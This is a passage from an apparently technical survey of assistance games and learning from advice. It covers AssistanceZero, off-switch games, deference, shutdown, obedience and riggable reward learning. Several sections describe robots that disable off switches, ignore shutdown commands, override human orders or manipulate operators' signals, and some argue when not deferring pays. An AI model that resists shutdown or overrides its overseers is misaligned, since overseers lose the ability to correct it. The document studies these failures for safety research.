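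Other researchers have given up guarantees to tackle much larger games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, counting air. Only the human sees a blueprint of the house. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each wrong one.

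The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house from a known blueprint, but hardly helped when the blueprint was hidden. If a block has a probability p of being right, placing it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing increases the reward only if the assistant is right more than half the time. Early in training it was usually wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing before it had learned to guess well. The shared reward also depended on the human's moves, which made it harder to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

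AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which simulates possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules. An assistant also needs to know what the human will do next and which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero's network therefore produces four outputs:

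- probabilities for the assistant's own next action
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- probabilities for the block type at each position in the blueprint
- probabilities for the human's next action

The search uses the predicted blueprints and human actions to simulate what might happen. Training then moves the output for choosing actions towards the actions the search preferred, and the predictions of rewards, blueprints and human actions towards what occurred in the games.

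The network predicts each position separately, so it outputs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Its output can't directly represent that a wall is either all oak or all brick, only that each block could be either. But the network can revise its predictions for the whole wall when the human places the first block.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 games, using houses that they had kept out of training:

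| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

To make PPO more active, they also tried rewarding it only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward if it stopped the human from building and did the work itself.

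### Which human should the assistant train with?

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated human may not help a real person. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant, and compared eight models of human behaviour, three of which are shown in the table. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what people did when they built alone.

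| Human model | Prediction error | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model approximates the noisily rational teacher that much of the theory relies on, and it predicted people worst. Pure imitation predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The researchers chose the third model, which predicted people almost as well and built at nearly their speed. Their assistant is the best partner they could find for one fixed model of a human, rather than half of an ideal joint plan. It doesn't have to assume that people teach, because it can learn from the model how they behave.

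The researchers used this model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that developers also use for language models. One learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The simulated human needed 245 building actions when working alone, 240 with the predictor, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. The researchers didn't include a version trained on people's ratings because a single step, such as moving left, is hard to rate.

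In a user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. Participants took significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

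### Does the trained network reason about the goal?

Shah considers assistance games a very good framework, but doubts that they will make advanced AI safe if that AI comes from scaling up deep learning. In deep learning, training searches for a program that scores well, and the resulting program makes the decisions. For the safety argument to apply, that program would have to remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples, and programs that behave the same way there may not all reason as an assistance game describes. Shah would find the approach more promising if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search.

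AssistanceZero partly answers this. It explicitly predicts the goal, and its search uses that prediction to plan during training. It also worked with real people and with houses it had never seen, so it did more than memorise its training games. But the assistant did just as well with the search turned off, using only the network's first output. In that version, the network can act without using its goal prediction, and its good results don't show whether it uses it. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, while Shah's worry is about situations unlike those in training. A related problem is that the PPO assistant, which trained on the same game with the same shared reward, learned to do almost nothing.

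The 2026 algorithms avoid the objection because their designers specify how the assistant uses what it observes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot updates its belief about the goal by a known formula, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove what their learners will achieve. But both methods need lists of actions and goals short enough to work through, and neither applies directly to a large language model.

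Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language models in assistance games. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would gain less from fooling the user because the judge would know the real task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would benefit from fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed. However, the assistant would still be a network trained to score well, and it could learn to satisfy the judge or the tests without estimating what the user wants.

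## When should an agent not take advice at face value?

In an assistance game, the robot treats everything the human does as evidence about a goal they share, but it shouldn't always do what she says, because she may make mistakes. In other settings, the teacher's advice may suit a different goal from the agent's. If the agent can influence what the teacher says, her advice is weaker evidence of what she wants.

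### Waiting at the off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game in which the human's only advice is whether to stop. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. The robot can act at once, for example after disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Both players receive the action's value to the human if the robot carries it out, and 0 otherwise.

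Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. If she never makes a mistake, the robot's options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm, because the human stops the action only if it would do harm. A robot that shares her goals therefore benefits from leaving its off switch in place, and doesn't need a separate instruction to protect it.

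This works only if her decision depends on the action's value. If lightning shut the robot off half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1. A robot that models the human as a random part of its environment therefore has no reason to let her keep control of the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p. Waiting is then worth

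0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, only if p, the probability that the human is wrong, is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts. More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability q, and q is above one half, waiting beats acting only if p is below 1 − q. In this game, the robot should leave the decision to the human only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

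A fixed p ignores the stakes, whereas a noisily rational human errs mostly when little depends on her choice. For this kind of human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They show that

gain from waiting = σ² × (her average sensitivity) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

Her sensitivity is how much the probability that she approves rises for each extra unit of value. The second term is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. Suppose μ is 2 and β, in the multiplying form from the first section, is 0.1, so she approves an action worth 10 about 73% of the time. If σ is 5, the gain is about 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the robot should act. If σ is 10, the gain is about 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, and it should wait. The robot's best guess is the same in both cases, but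 it has more to learn from her reaction when σ is 10.

However, too much uncertainty can also do harm. Suppose the human in the first example errs 45% of the time. Acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1.5. A robot programmed to think the action equally likely to be good or bad would value acting at 0 and waiting at 0.5, so it would wait and get 0.5 less on average than if it had acted. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

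### Does deference last?

As the robot learns what the human wants, it has less to gain from waiting. If the human never makes mistakes, the gain in the example is 10 × (1 − q), which is 4 when q is 0.6 and 0.1 when q is 0.99. Once the robot is certain that the action is good, even a tiny chance of human error is a reason not to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, for several models of human error, that when the human is not fully rational, a robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

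Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. They add that a robot that plans ahead might not defer even while it is unsure of the goal. If it expects to learn the goal by watching people, it may disable its off switch before gathering the evidence and acting on it. This cannot happen in the original game because the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

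Defenders reply that a robot that has really learned what people want doesn't need to defer, just as a self-driving car doesn't need to obey a toddler. They add that a robot with a sound model and a long future ahead of it has good reason to investigate thoroughly before doing anything drastic. They think the danger comes from robots that are certain and wrong, so designers should give the robot the right prior and the right model of how people behave.

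Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this puts the original difficulty back. The off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't write down the right reward function could rely on the robot to defer. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth illustrates this with an assistant, Rob, that is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a faultless Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only slightly more, because Rob is already 90% sure that she would like the hotel. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the value of asking falls to

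0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Rob therefore does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold depends on Neth's assumption that Alice is as likely to turn down a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. A noisily rational Alice would rarely turn down the hotel worth 90. But Rob could also mishear her, and the chance of that doesn't depend on how much the hotel is worth to her.

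Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Rob can listen to Alice and then decide for itself, listening can't lower the expected value. But with an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. The value of listening also depends on how Rob makes decisions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it.

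### A robot that is sure and wrong

Carey shows that a robot can disregard what a human says about her goal when its uncertainty doesn't cover its own error. In his example, the robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one, which is worth 2 if the human has goal A and −50 if she has goal B. The two goals are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the robot value the risky route at +54 under goal B. The faulty robot is unsure which goal she has, but it prefers the risky route under both, so nothing she says about her goal can change its choice. She loses 50 when the error occurs and she has goal B. This happens in 5% of cases, so she loses 2.5 on average, while the most she can gain from the robot is 2.

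A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot expects to earn more by continuing. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe route and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding fails if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the command works. A large reward for shutting down would remove the reason to avoid that place, but it would also make a working robot shut down. The designer could instead set the reward equal to what the robot expected from continuing, but then any small benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, would be enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously and that the robot has no incentive to remove,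 but does not construct one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a design by Nayebi that provably accepts correction without being uncertain about preferences. It ranks its priorities strictly, so no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Even a correct robot with a rational human may have reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

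| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human makes no mistakes in either case, but she doesn't know whether the code is legacy or modern, so her approval can't depend on it.

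If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had written, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and always waiting would be best. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make all the decisions. But they also construct games in which a smaller improvement, such as giving the human some more information or letting the players exchange a limited message, makes the assistant defer less often. A designer who wants a more deferential assistant therefore can't assume that giving the human more information will always help.

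### Orders and obedience

In the off-switch game, the human makes one decision about one action. Milli and colleagues let her give an order at every step, which the robot may refuse. They measure two things:

- *obedience*, the probability that the robot carries out the order
- *autonomy advantage*, the average extra reward compared with carrying out every order

For example, suppose a robot brings a human a drink every morning. Coffee is worth 1 to her and tea 0, but she orders the wrong one 20% of the time. A robot that always obeys earns 0.8 per morning on average. Another robot knows her error rate and starts with even odds on which drink she prefers. After nine orders for coffee and one for tea, the odds for coffee are about 65,000 to 1. From then on it brings coffee even when she asks for tea, which earns 1 per morning. Its obedience is 80% and its autonomy advantage is 0.2, which it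 couldn't have gained without disobeying her.

Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect later situations. The best robot then takes the action with the highest average reward across all the preferences the human might have, weighted by their probability. On average, it never does worse than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the two robots behave identically if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

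If the person giving orders never makes mistakes, her latest order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits her orders so far, so it is also best on average across them. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns her preferences well enough to improve on some of her orders, as long as its prior includes her true preferences.

In simulations with ten actions and ten features that the human might care about, the robot estimated her preferences by *maximum likelihood*, choosing those that made her past orders most probable. As it learned, its autonomy advantage rose and its obedience fell, until it carried out only the orders that were best for her. When the human was less rational, the advantage ended higher because the robot had more mistakes to correct, but it rose more slowly because her orders were less informative.

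A robot that uses maximum likelihood ignores its prior, so it is more obedient at first. It carries out the first order whenever any preferences could make that order the best choice. The method also tolerates a wrong estimate of the human's rationality. Suppose the drinks robot starts out 90% sure that the human prefers coffee, and her first two orders are for tea. A robot that weighs all the possibilities should bring tea if it thinks she errs 20% of the time, but coffee if it thinks she errs 40% of the time. A maximum-likelihood robot brings tea in both cases. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot that is best in theory may not be the best one to build.

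### Preferences missing from the robot's model

A wrong list of the things she might care about is more dangerous. Suppose the human never makes mistakes, but wants tea when she has a sore throat, which happens one morning in five. A robot that can't represent sore throats sees the same mixture of orders as before and draws the same conclusion. It refuses her tea whenever she has a sore throat, and its autonomy advantage is −0.2. The robot can't tell from the orders alone whether it is correcting her mistakes or overriding her wishes.

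In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than they would have by always obeying. Robots with extra features obeyed more than robots with the right model and eventually gained the full advantage of autonomy over always obeying. A designer who isn't sure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

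Milli and colleagues also propose a test that a maximum-likelihood robot can use to detect missing features:

1. Carry out the first orders without question. (The simulations used ten.)
2. For each of these orders, estimate the human's preferences from that order alone, and check whether the order is the best action under the estimate.
3. If it nearly always is, start acting on an estimate from all the orders. Otherwise keep obeying.

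Suppose a robot compares coffees only by strength and assumes that a person always prefers either stronger or weaker coffee. It can explain an order for the strongest coffee or the weakest, but never one for a medium coffee. If the person keeps ordering medium, the robot's model must be missing something. In simulations where the model lacked some features, robots that checked for orders they couldn't explain earned more reward than robots that didn't. When the model was complete, both did equally well.

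The test would not reveal the sore throat, however, because each order for coffee or tea makes sense by itself. It would also miss an error Carey describes, in which a robot treats two different actions as the same one and always carries out the worse version. The human always orders the better version, so the robot appears to predict her perfectly, passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. If the better version is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown command.

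### A teacher with another goal

Advice can also be correct for the teacher and wrong for the agent. If Alice knows the way to the museum and Bob wants to go to the library, her directions may still help him for part of the way. Wang, Ren and Zhang (2019), in *Helping an Agent Reach a Different Goal by Action Transfer*, work out when a teacher's advice helps an agent with a different goal. The teacher has learned the best route to its own goal from every starting point, and it shares the agent's environment, actions and costs. Its advice is right if the action it recommends is also a best action for the agent.

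For example, a teacher on a 3 × 3 grid might want to reach the bottom-left corner while the student wants to reach the top-left one. Moving left brings both closer to their goals from any of the six squares in the middle and right-hand columns. In the left-hand column, the teacher moves down, which would take the student away from its goal.

The teacher doesn't know the best route to the student's goal, but it can still help if that goal lies on one of its own best routes. If the best route to the museum passes the library, its first step is also a best step towards the library. The student therefore tells the teacher its goal. If one of the teacher's best routes from the student's position passes through that goal, the teacher recommends the first step of that route. Otherwise, it gives no advice. On the small grid, the teacher's routes lead only left and down, so they reach the top-left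 corner only from the other two squares in the top row. When the student's goal is that corner, the teacher recommends "left" on those two squares and gives no advice on the other four squares where "left" would also be right.

To get more help, the student can ask for the way to a *sub-goal*, a square from which it has already found a route to its goal. From the right-hand end of the middle row, it could ask for the way to the left-hand end. The teacher's route passes through that square, so the teacher recommends "left". This advice is less reliable because the best way to a sub-goal isn't always the best way to the goal.

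Wang and colleagues tested the method in a larger grid world with many pairs of goals. When the student could ask only about its actual goal, the teacher never gave wrong advice. The student learned faster than without advice, especially when the two goals called for similar actions, and found routes of almost the same length. With an earlier method that assumes a shared goal, the teacher gave some wrong advice and the student ended up with longer routes. When the student could ask up to 8 questions per square, it received more right advice and learned faster. With up to 32 questions, it learned faster still, but some of the advice was wrong and its final routes were slightly worse. Every teacher knew its own task perfectly, so the results don't show how well the method works when the teacher also makes mistakes.

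### Advice without knowing the student's goal

Sometimes the student can't or won't name its goal. Rosman and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *Giving Advice to Agents with Hidden Goals*, imagine a hospital advice system helping a lost visitor whose destination is unknown. The system has observed many people find their way to different places. For each location, it counts how many of the known routes use each direction. If two routes lead north from a junction and one leads east, it recommends north with a probability of about two thirds and east about one third. This effectively averages over the goals of the people observed, so the advice mostly reflects the building's layout, such as where the main corridors are.

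Advice costs something, for example if the hospital has to send a robot to deliver it, so the system also has to judge whether the visitor needs help. It compares the visitor's recent path with two models, one of a person who moves like the people it has watched and one of a person who wanders at random. Together they predict the visitor's next move. The system gives advice if its recommendation differs enough from that prediction:

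Σ θ(a) ln(θ(a) / P(a)) ≥ κ

Here θ(a) is the recommended probability of action a, P(a) is the predicted probability, and κ is the cost of giving advice. Suppose a junction has four exits and every known route leads north. If the system assigns probability 1 to the visitor wandering at random, P(north) is 0.25 and the sum is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it assigns 0.7 to the visitor moving normally and 0.3 to random wandering, P(north) is 0.775 and the sum is about 0.25. With κ at 0.5, a value Rosman and Ramamoorthy used in their experiments, the system gives advice only in the first case.

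The system was tested in a 30 × 30 maze with eight possible goals. Reaching the right goal earned a reward of 1,000, and anything else earned nothing.

| Type of agent | Average reward without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 50 | 900 |
| Moves at random but avoids walls | 50 | 750 |
| Always turns left | 150 | 750 |
| Heads straight for its goal | 100 | 800 |
| Learns by Q-learning | 150 | 1,000 |
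| Already knows the best route | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The gains are large partly because the system had watched experts travel to all eight goals. Most of a maze leads nowhere, so an agent that follows popular routes is likely to pass its own goal at some point. But the advice may lead an agent away from a goal that nobody has visited before. Rosman and Ramamoorthy reduce this risk by giving every direction some probability from the start. An agent that knows its own goal can also treat the recommendation as a hint and combine it with what it knows.

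In both systems, the adviser is honest and its goal, if it has one, does not conflict with the agent's. Neither system protects against an adviser who gains from misleading the agent. A later section discusses how corrupted advisers affect agents that let advisers choose for them.

### Steering the teacher's answer

Even honest advice loses its value if the agent chooses what the teacher will say. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) described an early version of this problem, in which an agent that is still learning its values has a motive to influence what they become. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the problem using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career in this example, so success as a banker earns a reward of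 10 and success as a doctor earns 1.

Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy changes the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. Here that average is the banker's reward if the child asks the mother, and the doctor's if the child asks the father.

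If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the average is half banker and half doctor whomever the child asks. The process is no longer riggable, but the child still has influence, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents disagree. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent can only find out about those facts:

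P(reward function | what the agent has seen) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | what the agent has seen)

where the sum runs over all the worlds the agent might be in. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either of them then reveals the same fact. It fails if they might disagree. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes banking the right career for certain, while asking him makes medicine right for certain. No single fact about that world could produce both results.

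An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get for becoming a doctor. But asking the father would have been better by 1 under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of the reward functions.

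Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong if the agent has influence. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should swap them, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning.

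### What it takes to prevent rigging

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use what the teacher would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to a goal written in a sealed envelope. An agent that will pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour can write in a goal of its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it will instead pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on.

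This was tested on a grid where the agent starts between a pile of money and a stethoscope, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The father stands one step away and the mother two. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct, and the scores in the table are based on it.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward | Reward with the remedy |
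|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown which | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother would say, but its reward function stays an equal mix of the banker and doctor rewards until it hears her answer. The agent with the remedy goes straight to the money. In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids asking because an answer would replace the banker half of its reward with the smaller doctor reward. It earns 4.9 by its own calculation. The two agents do equally well only when the parents are sure to agree, because asking the nearer parent then does no harm.

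An assistance game meets the condition for uninfluenceable learning, because θ stays the same and the robot can only gather evidence about it. But the robot may still manipulate the human's signals if it believes it can correct for the effect. *Human Control* (2023) gives an example in which an assistance-game agent does best by altering an operator's request and then decoding it. If the agent is wrong about how she responds to manipulation, it earns −2/3 on average, less than it would by shutting down. The game also needs an assumption about how behaviour reveals preferences. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* points out that a loose assumption could allow an AI to drug the human and treat her new behaviour as evidence of what she wants.

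Uninfluenceable learning requires designers to specify a lot in advance. Even in the career example, they have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. This is a problem for designers who expect to make mistakes like the sign error in Carey's example. If they fix the learning process in advance, they can't easily repair it, but if they leave it open to correction, the agent may gain by influencing the people who correct it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

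## Should the teacher step in, or should the agent ask?

Even good advice does little if it comes at the wrong time, and either the teacher or the agent can choose the timing. A teacher who decides when to step in has to watch the agent constantly. If the agent decides when to ask, the teacher is free until then, but the agent has to recognise when it needs help, and it may not notice that it lacks some piece of knowledge.

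Requests also differ in content. An agent on the lava grid could ask about the goal ("Do you mind if I cross the white squares?"), about the world ("Are the white squares slippery?") or about its next action ("Which way should I go from here?"). The agent can follow an answer about its next action without understanding the reason for it, but that answer may be useless anywhere else. Answers about the goal or the world can improve many later decisions, but the agent has to work out what follows from them. Most experiments test requests for the next action. These experiments show what tends to work, but they don't provide the formal guarantees discussed in the next two sections.

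### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, studied a learner that has its own reward but can also ask a teacher what to do. It asks whenever its confidence in a state is low, and it measures confidence by the gap between its highest and lowest action values:

gap(s) = (highest Q(s, a)) − (lowest Q(s, a))

If the gap is below a threshold, the learner asks the teacher for advice, takes the recommended action, and updates its action values from the result, as it would after an action it chose itself.

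A new learner whose estimates are all 0 has a gap of 0 everywhere, so it asks in every state. The gap then grows in states where it learns that some moves are much better than others. But a small gap can also mean that the choice hardly matters. Even after long training on the lava grid, the gap is only about 0.15 on squares with no pit nearby. With a threshold of 1, the learner would keep asking there forever, although it already knows the best move and the wrong one is only slightly worse.

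### Four ways to spend a budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, left the decision to the teacher, a program that has already mastered the task. It sees every state the student enters but can recommend an action only a fixed number of times. They calculated Clouse's gap from the teacher's action values instead of the student's, which makes it a measure of how much depends on the next move. Beside a lava pit the gap is about 201, so such squares are a good place to spend advice. They compared four rules:

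- **Early advising:** recommend an action in every state until the budget runs out.
- **Importance advising:** recommend an action only if the gap reaches a threshold.
- **Mistake correcting:** let the student announce its move, and respond only if the state is important and the move is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** do the same, but predict the student's move from its recent behaviour, so that it doesn't have to announce anything.

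In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 recommendations, about half the number of moves in one good game, and the student trained for 1,000 games. Some students received a crude description of the game, and others received a better one. Agents eventually average about 2,600 points with the crude description and about 3,800 with the better one.

With the crude description, all four rules made students learn faster. Mistake correcting and predictive advising worked best, followed by importance advising and then early advising. With the better description, early advising had no significant effect, and mistake correcting worked best. The most successful teachers of these students gave their advice gradually, spreading the budget over 20 games with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

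Teachers who could score only about 2,600 still helped students who had the better description, as long as the teachers used mistake correcting or predictive advising. The students later overtook them. The advice stops when the budget runs out, so an imperfect teacher doesn't hold a student back forever, though it can in Zhan and colleagues' analysis.

Predictive advising depends on how predictable the student is. When teacher and student had the same description of Pac-Man, the teacher predicted about 80% to 86% of moves correctly. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, it predicted only about half correctly, and predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising. Torrey and Taylor made two choices that favoured advice. They reported results for the best of ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student, although a teacher could not know the best threshold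 in advance. They also gave students low initial estimates, because a student that starts with high ones tries every untested action before it repeats a recommended one.

### What does the teacher's attention buy?

All four rules require the teacher to look at every state until the budget is gone. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) asked how much of this attention is necessary. They used Pac-Man with the better description and let each student practise alone for 100 games first. The student could ask under one of three rules: when its own gap was small, as in Clouse's method, when its gap was large, or when the state was unlike any it had visited. In a joint method, the student asked for attention when its gap was large, and the teacher looked at the state and decided whether to correct the move. After giving advice, the teacher kept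 watching until the student no longer needed help.

| Who starts | Average score after 200 games | States the teacher looked at | Games until the budget ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (mistake correcting) | 3,056 | 72,382 | 90 |
| Student | At most 2,688 | At most 6,359 | Fewer than 40 |
| Both | About the same as with the teacher | 64,711 | 140 |

Students did much better when the teacher chose when to advise them, but this took at least eleven times as much of the teacher's attention as letting students ask. Students who asked still did better than those who had no advice, and the three rules for asking worked about equally well. The joint method kept the full benefit and saved about 11% of the teacher's attention. It saved far more, about 92,000 states, after students had practised alone for 300 games, because they could better judge which states were important.

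However, the joint method spread the teaching over more games. Amir and colleagues point out that this matters little to someone already sitting in a self-driving car, but a lot to an expert who has to come to a laboratory. Every teacher in the study was a program, so the table reports the number of states rather than human effort.

The student's judgement helped, since a student that requested attention at random half the time learned less and used more of the teacher's attention. But Clouse's rule did worse than random requests when the student used it to call the teacher. It picked out states where little was at stake, so the teacher usually found nothing worth correcting. Asking about unfamiliar states had the same drawback, except for students that had practised without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time. On their own, these students never learned to use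 the pellets because they had already learned to ignore them. For them, the unfamiliar states were often the important ones, and asking about them worked better than before.

Amir and colleagues expect a rule based on importance to suit tasks such as driving, where one wrong move can have severe consequences. If an agent can easily reverse its mistakes, as when it maps new territory, they expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful.

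### Confident about the wrong goal

The Pac-Man students could correct their estimates because they still received a reward. An agent that has finished training may have no such check, and it may meet situations that its training never included. It therefore needs a warning sign that it can compute by itself. Researchers have tried several:

| Warning sign | The agent asks when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
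| Low confidence | Its likeliest action has a low probability | An agent can be confident and wrong |
| Indecision | Its probabilities are spread over several actions | Several actions may be equally good |
| Anomaly | Its observations differ from those in training | Many differences don't matter, and a small one that does may go unnoticed |
| Disagreement | Versions of its network with random parts switched off disagree | In a new environment, they may disagree everywhere |
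| Repeated failure | Several attempts have failed | The harm may already be done |

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the first three in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. In the test levels the coin was elsewhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as a mentor and supplied the next action on request.

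The researchers first recorded the agent's confidence during training. In the test, the agent asked for help whenever its confidence fell below a chosen level, such as the 20th percentile of the recorded values. This rule and four similar ones, including one based on indecision, raised the score even when the agent rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the far right. Passing the coin did not make it uncertain, because it had learned to go right regardless of the coin.

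An anomaly detector did somewhat better, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image, where the coin takes up only a few pixels. For the same number of requests, an agent that asked at random did about as well as one that used the detector and clearly better than one that used the confidence rules. Random requests were spread throughout the level, so some came before the mistake.

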